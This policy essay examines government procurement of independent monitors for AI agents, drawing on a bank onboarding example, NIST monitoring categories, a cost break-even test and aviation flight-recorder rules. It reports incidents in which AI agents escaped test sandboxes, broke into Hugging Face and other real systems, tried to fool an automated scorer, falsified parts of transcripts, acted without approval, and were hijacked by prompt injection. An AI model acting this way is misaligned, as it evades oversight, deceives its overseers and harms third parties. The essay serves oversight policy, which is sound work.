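# Government procurement of independent monitors for deployed AI agents

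## What an independent monitor is and what a state could do about one

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, such as sending payments, editing files or running code, with little step-by-step human direction. A monitor is a second system, usually also an AI model, that reads what the agent does and flags or stops suspect actions. Today the monitor mostly comes from the vendor (the company that builds or sells the agent) or the deployer (the organisation that uses it, such as a bank or a public agency). The policy question is whether monitors should instead be independent, meaning that they come from suppliers that neither the vendor nor the deployer controls. Government procurement here means that a state buys, funds or requires such monitors.

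Agents have only recently begun to act on this scale. Tools that edit files, run code or carry out financial transactions made up 27% of the tools agents used in November 2024 and 65% in February 2026, according to *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026). Agents' failures can also look different from a chatbot's wrong answer. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine for a month. Claude found good suppliers and stocked what people wanted, but it also kept selling metal cubes below cost and giving steep discounts to employees who asked, and the machine lost money. Any one of those sales might look like a promotion, so a reviewer would have to read the whole month's record to see the problem.

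### A bank's agent, step by step

Srikumar and Nguyen give the example of a bank that uses agents to bring in new clients. In a slightly fuller version, a customer applies online for an account by entering her name and address and uploading a photograph of her passport. The bank's agent, which a software vendor built around another company's language model, sends the photograph to an identity-checking service, which returns a match or a mismatch. The agent also pulls her file from a credit bureau. It then compares the results with the bank's rules, writes out some reasoning, and calls the bank's account system to open the account. Each of these requests to another program is a tool call. No employee looks at the application unless the agent passes it on.

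The record of such a run is called a trace. It contains the inputs, the calls to the language model, the tool calls, the data touched, the outputs and, where available, the model's written reasoning. In practice nobody holds all of it. The model company has the model calls, the identity service has a log of its own check, and the bank has the finished account. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) describes the same split for AI products in general. The firm that makes the application receives its users' data, and the firm that hosts the model also processes that data, though its customers often expect it not to look at it. Gardhouse and colleagues add the makers of the tools. Much of what an agent can do, and much of the risk, comes from its tools, yet their makers fall outside the main categories of firm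 that the EU's AI Act regulates.

Several things could go wrong with the application. The passport image might contain hidden instructions to treat the identity check as passed. Planting instructions in material that an agent reads is called prompt injection. Srikumar and Nguyen cite a 2025 case in which text hidden in a web page led Perplexity's Comet agent to a user's banking site to extract the login details. The agent could also fail without an attacker. The identity service might time out and the agent might open the account anyway. Or the agent might turn down applicants from one district more often than it should, which nobody could tell from a single trace.

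### Where a monitor can sit

A monitor inside the vendor's platform reads the inputs, the model's reasoning and each tool call in real time. This is the best position for working out why the agent acted, and probably the best for catching the doctored passport, since the planted instruction may appear in the reasoning. But the vendor does not normally have the bank's records, so the monitor could not tell whether someone had used the same passport to open three accounts last week.

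A gateway is software between the agent and its tools that tool calls pass through. A monitor there can apply a simple rule, such as holding the call that opens the account until the identity service has returned a match. That rule catches both the timeout and the attack, and it requires no insight into the model. But the monitor misses any call the agent makes to a tool by another route.

A monitor in the deployer's own systems reads results, such as the new account, the customer file and the transactions that follow. It can compare thousands of decisions, so this is the natural place to find the skewed refusals. The agent has usually acted by the time the monitor sees these results, although the bank can still freeze an account.

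The remaining possibility is an outside party that receives copies of traces from the bank, the vendor or both. It sees only what they send. If several banks send traces, it can notice the same forged passport being used at all of them, which no single bank could. But it can stop an account from opening only if the bank makes the agent wait for its answer.

A monitor is independent when neither the vendor nor the deployer it watches built it, chose it, or pays for it at its own discretion. Where the monitor runs does not settle the question. A monitor on another company's servers is not independent if the vendor hired that company and can drop it next year. One that runs inside a bank's gateway can be independent if a regulator picked it and the bank cannot replace it. According to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), outside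 assessment of AI in general could reduce conflicts of interest and bring in a wider range of expertise, but assessing AI systems well is still an unsolved technical problem, whoever does it.

### Recording, alerting, blocking

In any of these places a monitor can record, alert or block, and the three differ mainly in timing. Recording lets an investigator work out in March why the bank opened an account in January. An alert tells a compliance officer about an odd passport, perhaps a few minutes after the account has opened. Blocking halts an action before it takes effect, so the account stays closed until somebody clears it. The drawback of blocking is that every customer has to get through the monitor's check, and each mistaken block delays an honest customer.

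The value of an alert depends on who receives it and when. Srikumar and Nguyen report that in March 2026 an agent inside Meta exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours before anyone caught it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) is about human overseers, but its definitions also suit independent monitors. It defines monitoring as the ongoing observation of a system's behaviour against benchmarks, and intervening as the action that follows when that observation reveals a risk. To intervene, an overseer needs enough understanding to recognise the problem and enough control to act on it. An outside monitor that can only email a bank's help desk may have the understanding but lacks the control.

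### Live monitoring, testing and audit

A live monitor reads real applications as they arrive. Two other checks are easy to confuse with it. The vendor can test the agent on invented applicants before release, and an auditor can periodically inspect the bank's systems and practices after release, perhaps by sampling last quarter's files.

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) explains why tests before release leave gaps. Testers work in controlled settings, the same model can respond differently to the same input, and some models can detect that they are being tested and may behave differently in ordinary use. An audit examines ordinary use, but only after the fact. If an auditor discovers in June that the agent skipped identity checks in April, the affected accounts have already been open for two months. An auditor can also examine matters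 that never appear in a trace, such as who at the bank can switch the monitor off.

News coverage conflates monitoring with auditing. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, pledged to form an internal team to monitor model safety and to hire an external auditor, both by 31 December 2026. Under that pledge the companies' own staff do the monitoring, not the auditors, as the headline suggests.

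### The six kinds of monitoring in NIST AI 800-4

Specialists have not settled the vocabulary either. The study by Rao and colleagues is report AI 800-4 from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at NIST, the US standards institute. At the workshops behind it, someone asked, "What is the difference between monitoring and an audit?" The report leaves that question open. It defines monitoring very broadly, as any measurement of a system after it goes into at least partial operation, so a one-off field study would count alongside a live monitor. Rao and colleagues distinguish six kinds of monitoring, and the right-hand column below applies each to the bank.

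| Kind of monitoring | What it measures | A question about the bank's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Does it misread the new passport design? |
| Operational | Whether the infrastructure gives consistent service | How often does the identity service time out? |
| Human factors | Quality and transparency for the people involved | Can a refused applicant find out why? |
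| Security | Openness to attack and misuse | Do uploaded files contain planted instructions? |
| Compliance | Adherence to laws, standards and internal rules | Did an identity check come before every new account? |
| Large-scale impacts | Wide downstream effects | Are refusals shutting one district out of banking? |

CAISI's staff started with 23 papers and a draft set of categories, which they drew up partly by having three language models sort the abstracts. In April and May 2025 they held three online workshops: one for 33 federal employees, one for 26 outside specialists, and one for 157 attendees from NIST's AI Consortium. About 200 of the participants came from outside government. The three attendance figures add up to 216, though an appendix gives a total of over 250. The reading list grew to 87 papers, with a cut-off in June 2025, and two reviewers sorted the workshop remarks into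 categories. Nobody recorded the sessions, so the quotations come from notes. The report is a good catalogue of what worried practitioners in the spring of 2025, but it cannot be used to estimate how often or how badly monitors fail.

Rao and colleagues report questions but no consensus about who should do the monitoring. Workshop attendees asked who is responsible, who can act on a finding, and how to turn third-party evaluations, which are often one-off events, into something lasting. One asked how anyone could trust companies' internal compliance monitoring given so many compliance failures. Compliance is arguably the category closest to a regulator's purpose, but it and operational monitoring got the least attention in both the workshops and the papers.

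There are no trusted standards for monitoring methods or tools. Workshop attendees knew that commercial products existed but not whether they worked ("Has anyone assessed them?"). Logs are scattered across different systems, and outsiders can see little of what an application does with its data. Privacy law and promises to business customers can prevent a firm from sharing its logs. Some attendees did not know what the plan was once a monitor had found an anomaly. Others raised concerns about cost, especially for agents that work on long tasks, and about the possibility that a model might try to subvert the monitor. More than a year after the workshops, Srikumar and Nguyen still found no mature infrastructure for monitoring agents at the volume and complexity at which companies deploy them. A government that set out to buy a monitor for the bank's agent would therefore have to write much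 of the specification itself, because there is no accepted standard to cite.

### Four roles for the state

Stein and colleagues list several ways for governments to learn what AI systems in use are doing: ask companies for data, compel them to report it, support outside researchers with money and access, and hire their own analysts. They mostly have in mind statistics and incident reports, which are very different from halting an agent's bank transfer. For monitors of agents, a state can play one or more of four roles.

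The state can **buy** monitors for its own agents. Suppose the applicant wants a public benefit and the agent belongs to a welfare agency. The agency is then the deployer, and it can write a monitor into its contracts without any new law. US federal agencies already work under continuous monitoring requirements for AI, which Rao and colleagues trace to a White House budget office memorandum, M-25-21. However, if the welfare agency picks the monitor and can cancel its contract, the monitor is independent of the vendor but not of the agency. Some other public body has to choose the monitor for it to be independent of both.

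As a **funder**, the state pays for monitors that watch other people's agents, including the bank's. It might give grants to a university group or a non-profit, or pay a company to develop a monitor that any bank could install. Funding alone does not give the recipients access to agents' traces. Stein and colleagues note that outside researchers often have only public sources, and suggest that governments also help them get non-public data. And if a bank can decline the subsidised monitor, it still decides who monitors its agents.

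As a **maker of a mandate**, the state requires the bank by law to have a monitor, and can leave the industry to pay for it. Stein and colleagues cite a British precedent for compulsion, the Digital Economy Act 2017, which lets the national statistics office require businesses to hand over specific data. A law that only requires every bank to monitor its agents lets the bank pick the monitor, so making the monitor independent takes a further rule about who selects it and who can dismiss it.

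Finally, the state can be the **operator** of a central system, run by public employees or a contractor, to which all banks send traces. Only this arrangement guarantees a view across the whole sector. In the closest example Stein and colleagues describe, the same statistics office regularly receives aggregate data from payment companies by voluntary agreement. A live feed of individual applications, including passports and credit files, would be far more intrusive.

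Governments have mostly not adopted live outside monitoring so far. China's guidelines of May 2026, as translated in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, call for tools that can detect and block non-compliant behaviour by agents. They also encourage industry to develop monitors, but their chapter on security does not require anyone to use an outside one. The EU's AI Act relies largely on reports that companies file before a product reaches the market, as Gardhouse and colleagues describe, and its duties for high-risk systems, including logging, will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. In the United States, the companies' pledges are voluntary, and the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI* concerns periodic audits.

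## Deciding whether the state should step in

Companies that use agents already have some reason to monitor them. A bank whose agent opens accounts for fraudsters loses money, so it will pay for some monitoring even if no law requires it. According to Reuters' *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (2026), several large and mid-sized US banks have reacted to incidents at technology firms by restricting which systems and passwords their own agents can reach and how long those agents can keep working. The banks have also become better at detecting and stopping harmful activity. Anyone arguing for state action has to explain why efforts like these would still leave too little monitoring, or the wrong kind.

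### Why companies may buy too little

Probably the most important reason for the state to step in is that much of the harm falls on people other than the agent's operator. If a bank's agent opens an account in a stolen name, the victim may spend months repairing her credit file, and the bank has little reason to pay to prevent that. Customers who use their own agents may also be liable. Michelle (2026) reports in *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* that large US banks have told customers they could be financially responsible for an agent's errors. Sometimes the victim has no connection to the agent. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. In such cases the hacked company pays for the cleanup, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Agents Broke Out, and California Sent the Bill* (2026).

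California has sued OpenAI over the break-in, and Arizona has opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI and other companies (Claims Journal, *Arizona Investigating OpenAI, Others Over Possible Rogue Agents*, 2026). If courts reliably made AI companies pay for such harm, this reason for intervening would be much weaker.

Buyers also find it hard to judge a monitor. A bank soon learns what a monitor costs and how often it annoys honest customers, but not how many harmful actions it missed, because a missed action looks like an ordinary one until the loss turns up. So a seller may get no reward for doubling the detection rate, and one whose monitor rarely raises an alarm may look good. *Required Evaluations* (2024), part of a report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), collects public comments on a similar problem in auditing. One commenter, Farley,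 expected market incentives to favour lax audits, if they had any effect, and wanted government to protect auditors' independence.

A related complaint is that AI companies assess themselves. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argue in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* that the public knows about last summer's break-ins only because the companies chose to disclose them. Freedman, who heads the organisation Fathom, and Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, support the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress. It would license independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that would check whether a company's safety framework keeps catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds. Their argument about disclosure is persuasive, but an IVO that reviews a framework would not necessarily be reading agents' traces when something went wrong.

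Finally, a vendor's monitor usually covers only that vendor's agents. OpenAI offers an "auto-review" mode in its coding agent, Codex, in which a second model reviews tool calls that need elevated permissions before they run. A company that also uses a rival's agent needs another way to monitor it. Monitoring is even harder for banks when customers use their own agents to access their accounts, because the bank can't see the agent's reasoning or what it does elsewhere. Major US banks have blocked such agents from making transactions.

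### Three incidents and who noticed them

In March 2026 a software engineer at Meta used an in-house agent to analyse a technical question that a colleague had posted on an internal forum. The agent then posted an answer without the engineer's approval, as The Information first reported. According to The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*, another employee followed the advice, and for nearly two hours employees without authorisation could access systems with sensitive company and user data. Meta rated the incident at its second-highest severity level and said that nobody had misused user data. The Decoder does not report who noticed the exposure.

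This incident is a good argument for approval rules but a weak one for independent monitoring. A gateway rule that held every forum post until the engineer approved it would have kept the advice off the forum, and Meta could have written that rule itself. An outside monitor would have done no better, because the trace showed a plausible answer to a technical question, and recognising the danger required knowing how Meta's permissions worked. And an employee, not the agent, took the step that exposed the data.

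The break-in at Hugging Face was far more serious. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks, some possibly unsolvable. The agents worked without the safeguards OpenAI applies for customers, in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that were supposed to have no internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents found previously unknown flaws in an internal server for software packages, used the server to reach the internet, and turned it into a message board. On 11 July they began running code on Hugging Face's servers. About 1,200 agents used the board and roughly 700 joined the attack, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

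Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to notice the attack, through a system that uses language models to separate real signals from noise in security data. The company announced the intrusion on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), without knowing whose model was responsible. According to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI received an alert about odd activity on its own network on 19 July, and its staff connected the two events on 20 July. For several days, then, Hugging Face did not know who had attacked it, while OpenAI had traces of the attackers that it had not searched for signs of an attack.

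OpenAI had earlier warnings. In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet. On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out the package server. The people leading the response either did not know about the message board or did not grasp its significance, so OpenAI rebuilt the server and resumed testing.

Monitoring might well have prevented the break-in. OpenAI already had monitors that read models' written reasoning, but it did not run them on these tests. It now believes they would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably generous, because it is based on the monitoring system in use in August, after OpenAI had studied the incident, and because OpenAI has an interest in showing that its tools work. The main failures were that the monitors were off and that what one team saw in May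 did not reach the people who could stop the runs. An outside monitor with a legal right to cover every run would have fixed the first failure, but it would have helped with the second only if it could alert someone who was obliged to act. A law covering only deployed agents would not have applied, because these were internal tests.

OpenAI afterwards let Wijk and Cotra, of the evaluation group METR, and Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, spend a total of six days on its premises. They took no payment. OpenAI could redact non-public information, though they state that they noted any other removal that was important to their conclusions. In its first disclosure, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the models had broken in to get test solutions, but Wijk and colleagues found that the agents could already generate answers and were mostly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that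 they could fool it.

They also found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, always on a small scale. OpenAI says in its technical report that none of the tampering it observed reached the logs its graders and monitors read. Both findings could be true if they concern different logs, but anyone running an outside monitor would want to know which logs it was receiving.

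After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. The search began on 23 July and by the next day had found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which a Claude model had broken into a real organisation's systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the prompts told Claude it had no internet access, but that a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm that supplied the test environment, had left a connection open. In one run Claude uploaded a malicious package to a public software registry, where it stayed for about an hour. Fifteen real systems downloaded and ran it. Claude used credentials from one of them, which belonged to a security company, to get further into the company's infrastructure.

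Neither of the two victims Anthropic had reached had detected anything. Of these incidents, the ones at Anthropic make the best case for an outside monitor, because the harm fell on third parties, the evidence had been in the logs since April, and finding it took two days once somebody looked. Anthropic lists real-time log monitoring among the measures that would have revealed the problem sooner. However, Irregular, an outside company directly involved in the tests, had not noticed the problem either, which suggests that an outsider helps only if its job is to read the logs.

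These cases are unusually well documented, and most come from laboratories' own tests. CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing* reports another. Incidents in ordinary use can be quite different. According to Mallett's *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (2026), the coding agent Cursor wiped a company's database in nine seconds in April 2026. An alert would have reached a person too late, so only a monitor that could block the action could have saved the data. But the company already had a strong reason to buy such a monitor, and it is hard to see why the state should have required it to.

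### Objections to state action

Most of the named objections come from comments to NTIA on whether government should require outside evaluation of AI. They concern audits, but many apply at least as well to live monitors.

Business Roundtable, which represents large companies, wanted industry to assess itself, and the Developers Alliance wanted accountability measures to be voluntary. A market has since developed for monitors, which the trade calls guardian agents. One seller, Cyera, offers a product named Agent Guardian. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents did damage without any attacker. Cyera profits from worry about agents, and the study cannot show how risky they are because it does not count successful runs. Still, companies can buy monitors today, and a public programme might crowd out products that would have improved anyway.

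Even with a market for monitors, buyers may still ignore harm to outsiders, and the market alone does not help them compare products. Some people in the industry also want more public information. In PYMNTS's *Who's Responsible When AI Agents Go Rogue?* (2026), J.D. Salbego, head of ClawSecure, argues that continuous monitoring and public safety ratings for agents would help banks. A guardian agent sold by another company is not necessarily independent of the vendor, because it may run on the vendor's model. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the July attack with commercial models, their safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own machines.

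OpenAI said in its comment to NTIA that voluntary commitments should suffice for at least some matters, including pre-deployment testing. The attack on Hugging Face came out of a different kind of test, since OpenAI never meant to release the main model involved. But there too, OpenAI chose the safeguards itself, and they failed to contain the agents.

Many commenters thought the methods were too immature to require. HRPA, writing about AI in employment, argued that government should not yet mandate third-party audits because there were no mature, accepted standards for evaluating bias. The technology trade group TechNet also called a mandate premature. NTIA acknowledged the lack of standards but argued that requirements, where warranted, would encourage better evaluation. Freedman and Hadfield similarly argue that a licensing regime would create demand that draws engineers and insurers into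 the field. These arguments are stronger for audits than for blocking monitors. A poor audit wastes money, but a poor blocking monitor also turns away honest customers every day until somebody replaces it. Immaturity is therefore a good reason not to require blocking monitors yet, and also a reason for the state to pay for testing them.

Perhaps the best alternative to monitoring is to constrain agents by design, giving them few permissions and running them in sandboxes. Much of US banks' current work takes this approach. OpenAI's experiments after the incident also support it, showing that the prompt and surrounding software used for ChatGPT customers could cut its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. Srikumar and Nguyen reply that constraints depend on predicting failures, and that monitoring is for the ones you cannot predict. The July cases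 support their view. OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox that its agents escaped, and Anthropic thought that its test environment had no internet connection. Constraints are usually cheaper and should come first. Whether a monitor is worth buying then depends on how much harm remains.

A mandate could also keep a poor method in use. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic cut the computing overhead of one set of safety classifiers from 23% to about 1% by running a light check on everything and a more intensive one only on what the light check flagged. A law based on the older design might have preserved the higher overhead. The usual remedy is to specify results instead of methods, but there is not yet an agreed way to measure a monitor's results.

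The cost would burden small firms most. The US Chamber of Commerce's technology centre told NTIA that an audit could cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. The Certification Working Group countered that such costs are modest next to the cost of developing an AI system. That may be true for developers, but it doesn't show that a small firm that only uses such a system could afford an audit. Protofect, another commenter, gave a more useful reply by suggesting tiers of auditing. Tiers would also partly address the concerns of Salesforce and SIFMA, a securities industry group, which NTIA cites as objecting to requirements that ignore risk. Tiers based on risk make more sense here than tiers based on size, because a ten-person firm can do a lot of damage if its agent moves other people's money.

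Live monitoring also raises much more concern about state surveillance than occasional audits do. Traces may contain customers' passports and credit files and, after an attack, stolen passwords. Hugging Face counted it as an advantage of its local model that none of this material left its own systems. OpenMined, a group that works on privacy technology, suggested to NTIA that auditors should be able to ask only specific questions instead of receiving all the underlying data. That would work for checking whether an identity check came before every new account, but much less well for finding behaviour that nobody had thought to ask about. The privacy problem therefore gets worse as monitoring becomes more open-ended.

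Official backing might also create false confidence. The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, which represents health insurers, told NTIA that third-party audits were an immature way to detect or reduce bias. If the state approves a monitor that misses most of the important problems, a bank may dismiss the employees who used to spot-check its agent and end up worse off. The best protection is probably to publish what a monitor misses and to keep testing it after approval. That costs money every year, and a government unwilling to pay should not endorse the monitor.

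### A break-even test

A rough calculation helps in weighing these arguments. Let H be the harm, in money, that an agent can be expected to do in a year to everybody, after sensible constraints on its design but without the monitor. Let r be the share of that harm the monitor would prevent. Let M be the yearly cost of monitoring and W the yearly cost of work that the monitor wrongly stops. The monitor is worth having if

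H × r > M + W

or, put another way, if H is greater than (M + W) / r.

Suppose, using invented figures, that monitoring the bank's agent costs $1.2 million a year, that wrongly stopped applications cost another $0.6 million, and that the monitor prevents 40% of the harm. The total cost is $1.8 million, so monitoring is worthwhile only if the expected annual harm without it exceeds $4.5 million. If that harm is $6 million, the monitor prevents $2.4 million of it and leaves society $0.6 million better off.

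Suppose the bank bears only a third of the harm, and its customers and third parties bear the rest. The monitor would save the bank $0.8 million but cost it $1.8 million, so the bank would not buy it. Total harm would have to exceed $13.5 million before the bank gained from buying it. When total harm is between $4.5 million and $13.5 million, the monitor is worth buying for society as a whole but not for the bank, so there is a case for a subsidy or a requirement. Liability could narrow this range. With harm of $6 million, the bank would buy the monitor voluntarily if the courts made it pay for more than three quarters of the harm.

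State action has its own costs, such as inspectors and certification. In the example, these must be less than $0.6 million a year for each such bank, or the policy would lose money even though the monitor works.

The result is sensitive to errors in any input. If false alarms cost $1.2 million instead of $0.6 million, the break-even harm rises from $4.5 million to $6 million and the gain disappears. The share r also depends on what people do with an alert. For example, somebody at OpenAI saw the message board in May, but this didn't prevent anything.

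A harder problem is that most of H may come from rare disasters. A 1% yearly chance of a $500 million loss adds $5 million to H, enough to justify the monitor even without any other harm. A 0.5% chance adds $2.5 million, which is not enough on its own. Nobody can currently tell those two probabilities apart for a bank's agent. The available statistics don't help much. PYMNTS found that 57.1% of companies with at least $1 billion in revenue reported incidents or losses involving malicious bots and AI agents, but that figure combines bots with agents and doesn't include the size of the losses.

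The test must also compare an independent monitor with whatever the bank would otherwise use. Suppose the vendor's own monitor already prevents 25% of the $6 million in harm, and an independent one in its place would prevent 40%. The independent monitor then prevents an additional $0.9 million of harm, and it is worth having only if it adds less than that to the costs. The general case for monitoring agents is quite strong, but many advocates of public intervention use it to justify independent monitors without making this comparison.

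### Matching the result to an option

The reason that private buying falls short matters as much as the size of the gain, because each option fixes a different problem.

| What the state finds | Option | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor costs more than it saves, or the deployer bears most of the harm and can judge monitors | Leave it to the market | A coding agent that can damage only its owner's files |
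| Deployers bear most of the harm but cannot tell good monitors from bad ones | Publish standards and test results | Banks choosing among guardian agents |
| The harm is large but no monitor yet prevents enough of it | Fund development and trials | Detecting agents that cooperate without permission |
| A tested monitor passes for society but not for the deployer | Require it | An agent that opens accounts in strangers' names |
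| The harm shows up only when several firms' records are combined | Operate a central system, or appoint someone to | One forged passport used at many banks |

The value of r for the bank's agent is still unknown. Without it, a government cannot show that a general requirement for independent monitors would pass the test, so standards and funding are better places to start. A trial that measured r on real applications would be valuable even if the result were disappointing.

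The state could sooner impose a narrow requirement that banks use the gateway rule, which holds each new account until the identity check has passed. The rule is inexpensive and should stop nearly all of the accounts that the agent would otherwise open without a match. The bank could run the check itself. If the state then worried that banks would switch the check off during busy periods, as OpenAI left its monitors off during tests, it could have an independent party confirm that the check was running, which would not require reading any passports.

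A central system is the hardest option to justify. In the Hugging Face case, a body with both companies' internal records might have connected the attack to OpenAI's agents days earlier. But those records included stolen credentials, and holding them would have made the body an obvious target for another attack. A more modest system would collect alerts instead of full traces. An alert from Hugging Face on 16 July with the times and addresses of the intrusion might have been enough to make the connection, provided that OpenAI had a duty to check it against its own logs.

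## Setting what is recorded and who may read it: flight recorders

Every option in the previous section depends on records. The gateway can enforce the identity check only if it has the identity service's answer, and OpenAI could trace the July attack to its own agents only because it had kept their logs. Germer (2026) calls the FRONTIER Act a meaningful step in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, but warns that oversight begins too late without records made as events happen. A state therefore has to decide what to record, how long to keep it and who may read it. Aviation regulators have worked on the same questions since about 1960, and a state can learn from some of their mistakes.

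### How Australia came to require recorders

David Warren, a fuel chemist at a government laboratory in Melbourne, had the idea while helping to investigate the crashes of the Comet, an early jet airliner, in the 1950s. The investigators had almost no data. Warren had recently seen a pocket recorder that stored sound on steel wire, and he thought that wire might survive a fire and that the crew might have said what was going wrong. (The cause was in fact metal fatigue. A former colleague, Schofield (2010), in *Dr David Warren AO*, points out that nobody aboard would have had time to say anything.)

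By 1958 Warren had a prototype that stored four hours of speech and instrument readings, but hardly anybody wanted to buy one before the state stepped in. Australia's aviation department saw little immediate use for it in civil aircraft, and the air force expected "more expletives than explanations". EMI, a British electronics company, estimated the market at no more than 500 units a year. Voice recording also remained too controversial, according to Museums Victoria's *The Black Box Flight Recorder*.

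On 10 June 1960 a Fokker Friendship crashed near Mackay in Queensland, killing all 29 people aboard. The judge who led the inquiry recommended flight recorders, and the government made them compulsory on passenger aircraft from 1 January 1963. Schofield recalls the government announcing the requirement two weeks after the inquiry's report, but Museums Victoria dates the recommendation to December 1960 and the announcement to March 1961. Australia was the first country to require cockpit voice recording, according to the Defence Science and Technology Group's *David Warren*.

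The two domestic airlines bought recorders from American makers instead of Warren's. The American recorders held only 30 minutes of speech and were unreliable, and Schofield reports that they were out of service when an aircraft carrying them crashed at Winton. A broken recorder or agent log causes no trouble until somebody needs it. The simplest safeguard for a high-stakes agent is to make it stop working whenever its log fails.

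### What the rules specify

Airliners carry a voice recorder, which picks up conversation, radio calls and cockpit sounds, and a data recorder, which stores instrument readings. *Digital flight data recorders for transport category airplanes*, a US federal regulation in the eCFR, lists 91 readings, from the time to the status of a rudder valve. Jets made before October 1991 must record only the first 18 or 22, while those made after August 2002 must record 88. Newer Boeing 737s must record extra readings from the rudder system, which investigators blamed for two fatal crashes in the 1990s. The list grew as investigators found out what they were missing, so a list of what to record for AI agents should be easy to amend.

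Some details of the rule carry over well to agents. It has separate entries for the pilot's control inputs and the positions of the control surfaces, so an investigator can tell whether the crew gave the wrong input or the aircraft didn't follow it. It also covers warnings and whether the autopilot was on. Many entries apply only if the aircraft already has a source for the reading. The airline must keep the documents needed to convert raw values into units, because no one can interpret a stored "7" without knowing the scale.

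The data recorder must run from the start of the take-off roll to the end of the landing roll, keep 25 hours of data and carry a device that helps searchers find it under water. Technical standards require its memory to survive an impact of 3,400 times the force of gravity and a fire at 1,100 °C. For a software log, the nearest equivalent to this protected memory is a second copy that neither the agent nor anyone who has broken into its systems can access.

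### The lost recording of flight 1282

On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737-9 as it climbed away from Portland, Oregon. Eight people had minor injuries and the crew landed safely. The cockpit voice recorder kept only the latest two hours of sound, and it continued recording after the landing because it still had power. Under the airline's manual, the crew were supposed to pull the recorder's circuit breaker, but nobody did so before new sound had replaced the recording of the flight. "There was nothing on the cockpit voice recorder," said Jennifer Homendy, chair of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air accidents (Los Angeles Times, 2024).

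The NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025) explains how the loss of the cockpit voice recording limited the investigation. The captain and a flight attendant had been unable to hear each other over the interphone, and investigators could not work out whether anything besides noise was to blame. They therefore could not say whether the remedy was better equipment, procedures or training.

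Investigators still found out why the panel came off. Boeing workers had opened it during manufacture and closed it without the four bolts that secure it, and nobody had made the removal record that Boeing's process required. That missing record arguably mattered more than the missing audio. The equivalent for an AI agent is a record of changes to its model, instructions and permissions. People usually make those changes before the run that goes wrong.

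A recorder that keeps only the last two hours works best in a catastrophe, when the power fails and the recording stops. After a near miss, the aircraft flies on and the recorder records over the evidence. The NTSB lists 22 investigations since October 2018 that were hampered by overwritten recordings. Earlier, in 2017, an Air Canada crew nearly landed on a taxiway in San Francisco where other aircraft were waiting, and the recording was overwritten before airline officials understood how serious the incident was.

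The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, first tried to prevent the loss of cockpit voice recordings in 2003, when it advised airlines to add switching off the recorder to their checklists. Alaska Airlines had such an instruction in 2024, but the recording was not preserved. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) then asked the FAA to make preservation procedures compulsory for crews and ground staff, but the FAA's *Data Preservation for Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR)* (2026) is again voluntary advice.

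A longer recording is the better fix because it doesn't rely on anyone remembering to act. The UN's aviation body adopted a 25-hour standard in 2016 for large commercial aircraft built after 1 January 2021, and the EU has a similar rule. Either would have required a 25-hour recorder on a newly built 737-9. Congress ordered the change to 25 hours in May 2024, and the FAA's *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026) wrote it into the regulations for new aircraft. Existing airliners have until 16 May 2030 to comply, according to the FAA's *Requirements for Aircraft to be Equipped with 25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorders (CVR)*.

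Asking for enough recording time at the start would have been far cheaper than replacing recorders later. The longer recorder adds at most $5,209 to the cost of a new aircraft, while replacing an old recorder costs about $25,000, or some $582 million across the 23,273 aircraft in the FAA's estimate.

### Who may listen

The eCFR's *Preservation of aircraft wreckage, mail, cargo, and records* requires the airline to preserve the recorders and its other records after an accident. The recorder goes to the NTSB's laboratory, and the NTSB, not the airline, determines what it shows. Technical staff from the airline and the manufacturer may help only under the NTSB's direction. The NTSB is also separate from the FAA, which mattered in the Alaska case because the NTSB found that the FAA's weak oversight of Boeing had contributed to the accident.

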